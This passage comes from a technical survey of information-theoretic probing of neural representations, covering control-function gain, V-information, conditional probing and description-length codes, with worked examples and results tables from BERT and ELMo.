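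Nikolaou and colleagues also show that the inverse is practical to compute. Their algorithm, SIPIT, works through a text one position at a time, runs candidate tokens through the network, and keeps the one whose state matches. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without error. Attaching a good parser to SIPIT would produce an excellent decoder for syntax, but all of its knowledge of grammar would come from the parser. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a decoder never fails because the information is missing. If the information is always present, confirming its presence with a successful decoder reveals nothing new about the network.

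### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues still want a baseline, but theirs changes the states instead of the labels. A control function c turns each hidden state into something less informative. In their experiments, it identifies the word from the state and returns a fixed vector for that word, so nothing from the rest of the sentence remains. The gain is the information that this removes:

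G = I(Y; h) − I(Y; c(h)) = H(Y|c(h)) − H(Y|h)

The data-processing inequality implies that the gain cannot be negative. The gain is estimated by training one decoder on the states and another on the word vectors, then subtracting the state decoder's cross-entropy from the word-vector decoder's.

Zhu and Rudzicz argue that gain and selectivity are nearly equivalent if both use cross-entropy, because their errors have almost the same form, a difference between two KL terms. They also report that the two criteria agree closely across over 10,000 decoder settings on tags in English, French and Spanish, but the rank correlations between selectivity in accuracy and gain in cross-entropy were only 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14. They count this as agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within one criterion gave similar correlations (0.06 to 0.18). It seems more likely that all of these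 measurements are noisy.

### What multilingual BERT added to the words

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages. Their main control was fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector built partly from pieces of the word. Besides part-of-speech tags, they tested dependency labels, which name the relation between a word and the word it depends on, such as subject or object. The table gives the gains over fastText and the uncertainty that remained about the tags, both in bits. Because of rounding, some gains differ by 0.01 from the result of subtracting the uncertainties in the table.

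| Language | Training tokens (tags) | Left by BERT | Left by fastText | Gain, tags | Gain, dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.23 |
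| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.36 |
| Basque | 72,869 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.05 |

BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages on part-of-speech tags, but in all eleven on dependency labels, where its largest gain was about 12%, in English. Pimentel and colleagues infer that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple list of word vectors.

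The 12% understates the difference because it is a share of the labels' total entropy, 4.48 bits, most of which fastText already accounts for. FastText left 1.00 bit of uncertainty about the English labels, and BERT left 0.45, less than half as much. Accuracy rose from 78% to 91%.

The negative gains look like violations of the data-processing inequality, but the inequality applies to the true gain and not to the estimate:

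estimated gain = G + KL(control decoder) − KL(state decoder)

The estimate is negative if the decoder for BERT's states is far enough from the true probabilities. In Turkish, its KL term must exceed that of the fastText decoder by at least 0.13 bits. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to finite training data. A decoder for BERT's states has to learn to find the word in the state, while fastText supplies the word directly. The amount of data doesn't explain everything, since Finnish has far more than Marathi and still shows a negative gain. But Marathi's result is less reliable because its test set had only 412 tokens.

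A further control, one-hot vectors, shows how large these errors can be. These vectors number the words without indicating which are similar. If no two words share a fastText vector, both controls identify the word exactly, so the true gain over each must be the same. In Tamil, the estimated gain was −0.11 bits over fastText and 0.99 bits over one-hot vectors. The 1.10-bit difference must come from estimation, mainly from how well each decoder learned the task. With fastText vectors, a decoder can generalise from similar words to those it never saw in training, whereas with one-hot vectors it can only guess.

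Even with the best decoder, the estimated gain can therefore be higher or lower than the true gain. It is the difference between two cross-entropies, each an upper bound on a conditional entropy, and the difference between two upper bounds is not itself a bound. The 12% measures what these decoders could extract from limited data.

### Which premise to give up

With perfect decoders, both KL terms would vanish. The states would hold everything in the sentence s, the control would hold only the word w, and the gain would be

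G = I(Y; s) − I(Y; w) = I(Y; s|w)

This is how much the sentence reveals about a word's tag to someone who already knows the word. The formula no longer includes the hidden state, so its value would be the same for BERT, a better model or one with random weights. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that, using a perfect decoder, we learn about language and not about the network. They suggest that researchers who prefer simple decoders care about ease of extraction, meaning whether the network has arranged the information so that later computations can easily use it. They do not define ease of extraction, but they warn that counting a decoder's layers is not enough, because a single hidden layer can compute almost any function if it has enough units.

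The reasoning holds up well, so anyone who wants decoders to reveal something about a network has to reject one of its premises. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, reject the assumption that whoever reads the state knows the true probabilities. They imagine an agent that has seen only N labelled examples, d_N, and define

I_θ(h → Y | d_N) = H_θ(Y | d_N) − H_θ(Y | h, d_N)

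The two terms on the right are the cross-entropies of the agent's predictions without and with the state. Processing the state can increase this quantity, and a confusing state can make it negative. On English dependency labels, BERT and two related models made predictions worse when examples were scarce, while fastText improved them. With more examples, the related model ALBERT gave the most information. With unlimited data and an agent able to learn the true distribution, the measure converges to Shannon mutual information, so it can distinguish networks only by how it rises as examples are added. Pimentel and Cotterell consider a restriction to linear decoders arbitrary, but their own curves depend on the decoders they sampled (up to two hidden layers) and on the agent's prior assumptions about the weights.

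Description length counts the decoder's complexity, which the argument for the strongest possible decoder ignores. Other proposals limit the decoder to what the network's own components can compute, rather than measuring what an outside decoder of unlimited power could extract from a state. Tests that intervene on the states check whether the network uses the information, not how much there is. V-information measures how much information a state carries, but drops Shannon's assumption that the reader can compute anything.

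## V-information: what a limited decoder can extract

An encrypted letter has as much Shannon information about its subject as the plain text, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but any real reader gets nothing from it. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) therefore measure what a reader with limited computing power can extract. They fix a class of decoders, V, and define V-information as the difference between how well the best decoders in V predict a property with and without the network's state.

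### The definition

A decoder f takes a hidden state h and returns a probability f[h](y) for each possible value y of the property Y. It must also return probabilities when it receives no state at all. The symbol ∅ stands for this empty input. Two quantities then measure uncertainty:

H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]
H_V(Y|h) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[h](Y)]

H_V(Y) is the V-entropy, and H_V(Y|h) is the conditional V-entropy. E is an average, as before, and inf is the lowest value that decoders in V can reach or come arbitrarily close to. V-information is the reduction in uncertainty:

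I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|h)

V must also allow a decoder to ignore the state, a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If a decoder in V outputs probabilities P for some input, V must also contain a decoder that outputs P for every state and for ∅. Most neural networks meet this condition because training can set the weights on the input to zero.

### An example with two signs

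Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, a and b. Each is +1 or −1 with probability 1/2, independently of the other. Let V be the class of linear logistic decoders for yes-or-no properties:

f[h](yes) = σ(w₁a + w₂b + c)
f[∅](yes) = σ(c₀)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any score z into a probability. The weights w₁ and w₂ and the offsets c and c₀ can be any real numbers.

For the property "a is +1", the best decoder without the state sets c₀ to 0 and always outputs 1/2, so the V-entropy is 1 bit. With the state, a decoder that puts a large weight on a and none on b can give the correct answer a probability arbitrarily close to 1. The conditional V-entropy is therefore 0, and the V-information is 1 bit.

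The V-information about the property "a and b differ" is 0 bits. As with modifiers in the toy language, any weights that move the prediction toward the right answer for one state move it equally far toward the wrong answer for another. Logarithmic loss rises more for a confident mistake than it falls for an equally confident correct prediction, so the best decoder sets both weights to zero and again assigns probability 1/2.

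Finally, suppose the network adds the product ab as a third coordinate. The product is −1 exactly when the signs differ, so a large negative weight on it recovers the property.

| State | Property | V-information (linear) | Shannon information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | a is +1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| (a, b) | a and b differ | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| (a, b, ab) | a and b differ | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The example also shows why optional ignorance is necessary. Suppose V contained only decoders with w₁ = 1. Even the best of them would have to use a when predicting whether the signs differ, which would leave 1.17 bits of uncertainty. The best guess without the state leaves only 1 bit, so the V-information would be −0.17 bits. It would also be −0.17 bits for an unrelated coin toss. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a more realistic case, a decoder whose first layer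 stays frozen at random weights. That layer mixes the inputs, so the rest of the decoder cannot ignore one input and use another.

### How it differs from Shannon information

With optional ignorance, V-information is never negative. The best decoder in V that ignores the state has a loss equal to the V-entropy, and searching the rest of V cannot raise that loss. If the state and the property are independent, V-information and Shannon information are both zero.

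A linear decoder with an offset can also match the overall frequencies of the labels. For any class that can do this, H_V(Y) equals the ordinary entropy H(Y), and the decomposition behind the argument for the strongest possible decoder becomes

I(Y; h) = I_V(h → Y) + KL_V

Here KL_V is the smallest KL divergence between the true probabilities and the predictions of any decoder in V. Pimentel and colleagues treat this term as the error of an imperfect decoder, while Xu and colleagues treat it as information that V cannot use. The same trained linear decoder may therefore give a poor estimate of Shannon information but a good estimate of linear V-information. When V contains all functions, the KL term is zero and V-information equals Shannon information.

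Shannon information is the same in both directions, but V-information usually isn't, which is why its notation has an arrow. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with one-way functions, which cryptographers believe are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. The two signs are a smaller example. From the pair (a, b), linear decoders extract 0 bits about whether the signs differ. In the other direction, knowing whether the signs differ narrows the four possible pairs to two. A linear decoder with one score for each pair can use this to reduce the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1, so the V-information is 1 bit.

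Computation can also create V-information, as adding the product did. In Xu and colleagues' example, X is an encrypted text, t is the decryption algorithm, and V is a class of language-processing functions:

I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0

They describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) disputes this description, arguing that processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is only about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about Shannon information and remains true of it. No such inequality constrains V-information, so the proof that the states hold as much information as the sentence does not apply to it. V-information can therefore differ between two layers, or between a trained and an untrained network, even if no two sentences share a state.

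Xu and colleagues tested this on short videos of two moving digits. In one version the digits moved deterministically, so every pair of frames shared the same amount of Shannon information. But V-information, with V a class of image-generating networks, tended to fall as the frames got further apart. The researchers could use it to recover the order of frames less than 9 steps apart.

V-information can fall during processing too. In *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024) decoded the states of language models with each model's own output layer and measured how much a passage of text helped predict a question about it. The amount rose and fell from layer to layer. This is not strictly V-information, because they used one fixed decoder instead of searching for the best in a class, and some of their values are negative.

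Linear regression is another special case. Suppose Y is a number, and each decoder in V predicts a normal distribution with variance 1/2. With the state, the centre of the distribution is a linear function of h, and without it the centre is a constant. The negative logarithm of the probability density is then the squared error plus a constant, so

I_V(h → Y) = Var(Y) − (smallest mean squared error) = Var(Y) · R²

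where R² is the share of the variance that the regression explains, and the result is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Because these decoders cannot adjust their variance, the value can exceed the Shannon information. It also depends on the units. If one measures rainfall in millimetres instead of centimetres, its variance is 100 times as large, and so is the V-information that tree rings carry about it.

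The most serious loss is the chain rule. For Shannon entropy, the uncertainty about two variables together is the same in whichever order one learns them:

H(S, D) = H(S) + H(D|S) = H(D) + H(S|D)

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) shows that the symmetry of mutual information follows from the chain rule for entropy. V-information is not symmetric, so V-entropy cannot obey the chain rule. Let S be the pair of signs and D whether they differ. For linear decoders, H_V(S) + H_V(D|S) is 2 + 1 = 3 bits, while H_V(D) + H_V(S|D) is 1 + 1 = 2 bits. The chain rule would require both sums to equal the joint V-entropy of S and D. A researcher therefore can't combine measurements of V-information about several properties into a total for the state, although this is possible with Shannon information.

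### Estimating it from data

Nobody knows the true distribution of states and labels, so researchers estimate V-information from N labelled examples. Write Î_V for the value one gets by finding the best decoders on those examples. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4·R_N(V) + 2B·√(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

R_N(V) is the Rademacher complexity of V's log-probabilities, which measures how well they can fit random noise on N examples. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and is larger for more expressive classes. B limits the size of the log-probabilities, so no decoder in V may assign any label a log-probability below −B.

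Linear logistic decoders with unlimited weights do not satisfy this, since they can make the probability of a wrong answer arbitrarily small. If we require the absolute values of the weights and offset to add up to at most 5, the V-information about a is 0.99 bits instead of 1, and B is about 5.01 nats. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the second term of the bound is 0.44 bits, which is more than all but one of the gains over fastText that Pimentel and colleagues measured. Reducing this term to 0.04 bits takes a million examples, though the bound is a worst case and the actual error is probably much smaller.

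Limiting the weights also makes V-information depend on the scale of the states. If the network stores the product as ab/10 instead of ab, linear decoders with unlimited weights still extract 1 bit about whether the signs differ, because they can compensate with a larger weight. Decoders with limited weights extract only 0.32 bits. "Linear" therefore does not specify a single decoder class, and the guarantee applies only to the class with limited weights.

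In practice, researchers train one decoder with the input and another without it, and compare their losses on held-out data. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) acknowledge in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* that, for large models, training is not guaranteed to find the best member of V. The decoder can also overfit. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) fine-tuned four language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models began assigning lower probability to the right answers well before they started giving wrong ones. After ten passes through the training data, accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak, but estimated V-information was at its lowest.

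### Pointwise V-information

V-information is an average, and Ethayarajh and colleagues extend it to individual cases. Let g be the best decoder in V without the input and g′ the best with it. The pointwise V-information of an input x with label y is

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

Pointwise V-information (PVI) is the number of bits by which the input makes the correct label less surprising to the decoder. Its average over all cases is the V-information, but individual values can be negative. Suppose that a balanced yes-or-no label agrees with the sign *a* in 90% of cases. The best decoder assigns a probability of 0.9 to the label that agrees with *a*. Cases where the label agrees then have a PVI of 1 + log₂ 0.9 = 0.85 bits, and the others have 1 + log₂ 0.1 = −2.32 bits. The average is 0.53 bits.

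A negative PVI can occur because the state misrepresents the input or because the label itself is wrong. On CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the sentences with the lowest PVI were mislabelled. The scores also depend on the model. The correlation between different models' scores was above 0.80 on SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, but only 0.40 to 0.65 on CoLA.

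They also found that predictions started to fail at a PVI of about 0.5 bits on all three datasets they compared. This mostly reflects how classifiers choose an answer, rather than a natural threshold for representation. With three equally common labels, as in SNLI, a classifier is sure to choose the correct label if it gives that label a probability above 1/2, which corresponds to a PVI of log₂ 3 − 1 = 0.58 bits.

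### Conditional probing

The gain over fastText is an example of a common method, which takes the result for the state and subtracts the result for a baseline B, such as the word's embedding (its stored entry in the network). This difference can understate what the state adds, because the state and the baseline may carry different parts of the property. Suppose the property is the whole pair of signs, the baseline is a, and the state is b. Each gives 1 bit, so the difference is 0, even though the state supplies the sign that the baseline lacks.

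Hewitt and colleagues instead measure what the state adds to the baseline:

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

One decoder is trained on the baseline joined to a list of zeros, and another on the baseline joined to the state. In the example, comparing the two gives the correct answer of 1 bit.

For Shannon information, subtracting the baseline and conditioning on it give the same result whenever the baseline can be computed from the state, as a word's identity normally can. The two results can differ when decoders are limited, which helps to explain the negative gains over fastText. Conditional probing gives the word to both decoders, so its result cannot be negative, apart from estimation error.

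A form of the chain rule still holds for V-information. If V covers all the inputs together, the contributions of successive inputs add up to the total. For example, when the task is to tell whether the signs of a and b differ, linear decoders get 0 bits from a, 0 more from b, and 1 more from the product ab. With Shannon information, the bit comes from b instead, because a and b together determine the answer.

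Hewitt and colleagues used the method to test Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that ELMo's layer 1 beats layer 2 on parts of speech mainly because it makes words easier to identify. With linear decoders and ELMo's word embeddings as the baseline, the results in bits were:

| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
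| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Layer 1 still scores higher on parts of speech, but the gap halves from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so the suspicion was partly right. The sentiment figure for layer 1 drops slightly, which must be estimation error because the true value cannot drop. In RoBERTa, a later model with twelve layers above its embeddings, subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the part that fades is mainly what was already available from the embedding, while what the network adds from context persists much further into the network.

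### Two recent choices of V

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) uses V-information to compare networks. Stitching, an existing method, feeds the states of network A through a small trained map into the final layers of network B. If B's final layers predict the labels as well from A's states as from B's own, the two sets of states are functionally similar for that task. Almudévar and Ortega prove that any increase in loss from stitching equals the conditional V-information that B's states add to A's. Here V is the set of decoders made up of B's final layers, either alone or after one of the allowed maps.

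Almudévar and Ortega also measure how well A's states predict B's states themselves, using R². They tried three classes of map: rotations and reflections, the same with rescaling, and all affine maps (any linear map plus an offset). Across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image-recognition networks, similarity increased with each larger class. This had to happen if training found the best maps, because each class contains the one before. Two layers can therefore look different under one class and nearly identical under another, and Almudévar and Ortega call the need to choose V "a crucial design freedom". In the fully connected networks, the results for rotations with rescaling were closely tracked by CKA (R² = 0.937), a popular similarity score whose definition does not involve decoders. A researcher who reports CKA has therefore more or less chosen a V without stating it.

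Frey and Ethayarajh chose a much larger class, the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with all of its weights trainable. They measured how much usable information the text of product listings on the marketplace Etsy contains about whether an AI shopping agent would select the product. This information rose by 0.143 bits after the release of ChatGPT, over 40% of the largest possible increase. In a study with human readers, they found little or no change in the information that people could use.

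### V-information as a criterion

As a test of what a network represents, V-information improves on Shannon information. It precisely defines the ease of extraction that Pimentel and colleagues left undefined, and it can increase when the network does useful computation, such as finding the product of two signs. It also requires researchers to specify the class of decoders. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) similarly treats whether information is present and whether it is linearly decodable as separate questions. Finding 0.3 bits of V-information with linear decoders is a definite result about the states, and it is consistent with finding 0.9 bits with a larger class.

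But whether a state represents a property then depends on V and is a matter of degree. A state with 0.3 bits of V-information about a property counts as representing it under some thresholds but not others, and the theory provides no basis for choosing one. A value of zero also doesn't show that the information is absent, since a decoder outside V may still extract it. Xu and colleagues examined methods that train a network to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from a decoder. On three standard datasets, the methods worked against the class of decoder used in training but failed against others.

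Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property. They say the reasons for it should come from outside the theory, and they deliberately do not say which class is correct. One could take V from the network's own components, or require that it ignore differences in coding that don't matter, but V-information works equally well with a class chosen for convenience. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses a time limit T instead of V, defining information relative to programs that run within T, but someone still has to choose T.

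Limiting V also does not stop a decoder from memorising. Suppose the state has one coordinate for each English word, with a 1 for the current word and 0 for all others. A linear decoder with a weight for each pair of English and French words can output the usual French translation every time. The linear V-information would then include the whole translation, although the dictionary is in the decoder. Conditioning on the word would exclude the translation, but it would also exclude information about part of speech wherever the word alone determines it, even if the network codes that information systematically.

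V-information depends only on how well the best decoder in V performs. Hewitt and colleagues note that it does not measure how many examples are needed to find that decoder. If a network had a single coordinate that marked nouns, a linear decoder could identify them with one large weight and an offset. With one coordinate per word and a vocabulary of 50,000, the decoder would need 50,000 separate weights. Linear V-information about whether a word is a noun would be the same in both cases.

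## Description length: charging for the decoder

V-information does not count the length of the decoder's description. If a single coordinate marks nouns, the decoder needs only a weight and an offset, perhaps 32 bits in all. If each of 50,000 words has its own coordinate and half the words are nouns, the decoder is a list with one bit per word, or 50,000 bits. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) includes this length in its measure.

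### The sender and the receiver

They imagine a sender who has n hidden states with their labels, and a receiver who has only the states. The sender has to transmit the labels exactly, in as few bits as possible. If both already have the same decoder p, an efficient code needs

L = −Σ log₂ p(y_i|h_i)

bits, to within one bit for the whole message. This is the decoder's total cross-entropy, so training a decoder to predict the labels is the same as training it to compress them. Without a decoder, the sender can use a uniform code, which spends log₂ K bits on each label if there are K possible labels.

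But the receiver does not have the trained decoder, so the sender must convey that too, directly or indirectly. The description length is the total number of bits needed to convey the decoder and the labels. No code can average fewer than n·H(Y|h) bits, so Shannon information still limits how far the labels compress. But two sets of states with the same Shannon information can need codes of very different lengths. A short code means a simple decoder can express the relation between states and labels, or a few examples are enough to learn it. Voita and Titov call this the strength of the regularity.

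### Three ways to send a decoder

In a two-part code, the sender transmits the decoder's k weights θ and then the labels. The two people agree beforehand on a prior distribution α over the weights and on a precision ε to which they round each one. An event of probability P takes −log₂ P bits to report, and α(θ)·εᵏ is roughly the prior probability of the small box of weights around θ. The total is therefore

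L_two-part = −log₂(α(θ)·εᵏ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(y_i|h_i)

Halving ε adds k bits. This is wasteful for neural networks because most weights need less precision than the few that matter.

The variational code avoids the waste by replacing the single setting θ with a distribution β over settings. The sender uses a string of random bits to draw θ from β, and transmits it at an average cost of −E[log₂(α(θ)·εᵏ)]. Once the receiver has the labels, they can work out β for themselves and read back the random bits, which could have carried another message. The sender may therefore deduct them, and they amount to −E[log₂(β(θ)·εᵏ)]. The precision cancels, which leaves

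L_var = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(y_i|h_i)]

with both averages over θ drawn from β. The KL term is the cost of the decoder. Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If β has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the weight costs 3.3 bits, and with a standard deviation of 0.01 it costs 6.6. If β equals the prior, the weight costs nothing. Training minimises the whole sum, so a weight becomes precise only if this saves more bits on the labels than it costs. Voita and Titov used a version that also switches off entire units of the decoder.

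With the online code, the sender never transmits weights. The two people agree on the decoder's architecture, its random starting weights and its training procedure, and then proceed as follows:

1. They divide the labels into blocks that end at positions t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n. Voita and Titov ended the first block at 0.1% of the labels, the next at 0.2%, and so on, roughly doubling up to 100%.
2. The sender transmits the first block with the uniform code.
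3. Both people train the decoder on all the labels sent so far. They use the same data and the same starting weights, so they get identical decoders.
4. The sender encodes the next block with this decoder.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until the receiver has every label.

The total length is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_j Σ_i log₂ p_θj(y_i|h_i)

where j runs from 1 to S − 1, i runs over the labels after t_j up to t_{j+1}, and θj are the weights after training on the first t_j labels. The cost of the decoder appears in the early blocks, where it still predicts poorly. If the state has one coordinate per word, for example, the sender pays about one bit the first time each word appears and almost nothing afterwards, so the list of nouns again costs about 50,000 bits. To separate the decoder's share from the rest, Voita and Titov subtract the loss of a decoder trained on all the labels.

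### ELMo's real and random tags

In 2020, Voita and Titov tried both codes on the tagging task that Hewitt and Liang had used for ELMo, with the same random tags as a control. They deliberately used a decoder with low selectivity, which had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. There were 950,028 labels to transmit. Accuracies are in percent and codes in kilobits:

| Layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Variational, real | Variational, control | Online, real | Online, control |
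|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, which holds only the embeddings of single words, the decoder was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, since some real tags depend on context that layer 0 lacks. But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173, because the decoder had to learn the random tags one word at a time. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the embeddings encode the random tags better.

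If a kilobit is 1,024 bits, as Voita and Titov's compression figures imply, the online code for layer 1 used about 0.10 bits per real tag and 0.56 per random tag. With 45 possible tags, the uniform code needs 5.49 bits for either kind. Even the random tags compressed almost tenfold, so beating the uniform code is not evidence that the layer represents the tags.

The variational code also reveals how large a decoder each task needs. All the decoders started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and training left these:

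| Layer | Real tags | Random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406–33–49 | 427–214–137 |
| 1 | 664–55–35 | 824–272–260 |
| 2 | 750–75–41 | 815–308–481 |

On layer 1, the trained decoder keeps about 40,000 of its roughly 2 million initial connections for real tags and about 307,000 for random ones. Hewitt and Liang had shrunk their decoders by hand to make them more selective, but training with the variational code produces a small decoder wherever one is enough.

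Description length does not settle the older dispute about ELMo's layers. The real tags take fewer bits on layer 1 than on layer 2, which suggests that layer 1 represents them better. But random tags also take fewer bits on layer 1, since words are easier to identify there. If one subtracts the code length for the real tags from that for the random tags, much as selectivity compares accuracies, the difference is larger for layer 2 (602 kilobits) than for layer 1 (419). With description length, as with accuracy, one must still decide whether word identity should count.

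### Trained and untrained networks

In a second test, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a baseline that, like Hewitt and Liang's, had random layers above the trained embeddings. They used seven tasks, including labelling constituents (phrases), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing). The table gives the results for layer 1, except in the "embeddings" column, which is for layer 0. Online codes are in kilobits.

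| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, untrained | Code, embeddings | Code, untrained | Code, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Constituents | 86.4 | 77.6 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Dependency labels | 94.0 | 90.3 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Named entities | 95.0 | 93.5 | 40 | 35 | 27 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9 | 84.4 | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Coreference | 92.9 | 90.7 | 60 | 65 | 51 |
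| Relations | 75.2 | 69.1 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 |

The trained network gives a shorter code than the untrained one on every task. Voita and Titov conclude from compression ratios that context helps the untrained network at most half as much as it helps the trained one, but these ratios rise steeply as codes get shorter. Measured in bits, the untrained network's random layers save 62% as much over the embeddings as the trained layer does on parts of speech, and 68% as much on dependency labels. A random layer still mixes in information about neighbouring words, which seems to be most of what these tasks need. The random layers save only 12% as much on constituents and 9% as much on semantic roles, so the evidence that training matters is much stronger for those tasks.

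### Which settings remain

Voita and Titov argue that description length removes the need to search for the right decoder settings. They repeated the ELMo test using ten decoders with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, accuracy ranked the real and random tasks in the wrong order for eight of the ten decoders, while code length ranked them correctly for all ten. Code length also gave a more stable comparison between layers when only the random seed changed. With one seed, accuracy was 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2, and with another it was 97.38% and 97.48%, whereas the code lengths for the two layers stayed well apart.

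This is an advantage, but separating real tags from random ones is an easy test, and the ten decoders are all of the same kind. In closer comparisons, the choice of code can reverse the result. On layer 2, the online code for coreference is shorter for the trained network than for the untrained one (55 kilobits against 65), but the variational code is longer (56.8 against 54.3). For named entities, the online code is shorter for layer 2 than for layer 1 (26 against 27), but the variational code is longer (30 against 27). The two codes still agreed well overall, which surprised Voita and Titov because earlier work on images had found variational codes to be far longer than online ones.

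Researchers still tune their decoders. Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, studied whether Chronos-Bolt, a forecasting model from Amazon, encodes the frequency of a wave. They ran 100 trials with different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings to find the shortest online code. Raw code lengths depend on the number of examples, so they reported the share of the uniform code's length that the decoder saved.

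This kind of tuning is legitimate because the sender only has to tell the receiver which of the 100 trials to use, which takes less than 7 bits. More generally, trying M settings and keeping the best adds at most log₂ M bits, so even a wide search adds very little to the description length. Accuracy has no comparable adjustment for the number of settings tried.

The sender and receiver must still agree on the list of settings, and the number of bits needed to describe a decoder depends on what they already share. If the list includes a decoder with a built-in English–French dictionary, the sender can name it in a few bits, and the usual French translation of each word then takes almost no extra bits. If the list doesn't include that decoder, the sender has to spell out 50,000 entries of about 15.6 bits each, or some 780,000 bits in total.

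### The cost per label vanishes

The amount of data matters as well. Suppose a decoder has k weights and the two-part code rounds each of them to precision ε. At the best setting the loss is flat, so a small rounding error raises it in proportion to ε². Over n labels, rounding then adds about c·k·n·ε² bits, where c depends on how sharply the loss curves. Stating the weights takes about k·log₂(1/ε) bits. The sum

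k·log₂(1/ε) + c·k·n·ε²

is smallest when ε is proportional to 1/√n. More data therefore justify more precise weights, but only slowly. At this precision, rounding adds a fixed number of bits per weight, and stating the weights takes (k/2)·log₂ n bits plus another fixed amount per weight. If V is the family of decoders with these k weights, the description length is roughly

L ≈ n·H_V(Y|h) + (k/2)·log₂ n

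The first term is n times the conditional V-entropy, which is the average loss of the best decoder in V. With k = 10,000, the second term is about 100,000 bits for a million labels, or 0.1 bits per label. For a billion labels, it is about 150,000 bits, or 0.00015 bits per label. As n grows, the second term per label tends to zero, so the description length per label tends to the conditional V-entropy.

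The derivation assumes a regular family, in which the loss has a single minimum and rises in every direction away from it. Decoders with hidden layers break this assumption because many settings of their weights compute the same function, so the formula gives too high a value. For the 40,000 connections that remained on ELMo's layer 1, it gives about 388 kilobits, while the entire variational code took 85 kilobits. As labels are added, the number of bits per label needed to describe the decoder therefore approaches zero sooner than the formula predicts.

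Description length therefore only delays the problem of memorising. The French dictionary adds a serious penalty of 0.78 bits per word with a million words of text, but only 0.0008 bits per word with a billion. With enough text, a threshold on bits per label would accept the dictionary, even though the network had not changed.

### When more data change the ranking

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows that more data can also change which state has the shorter code. In its example, each input is a string of d random bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of bits in a fixed subset are 1. One state is a noisy copy of the label, and the other is the raw string.

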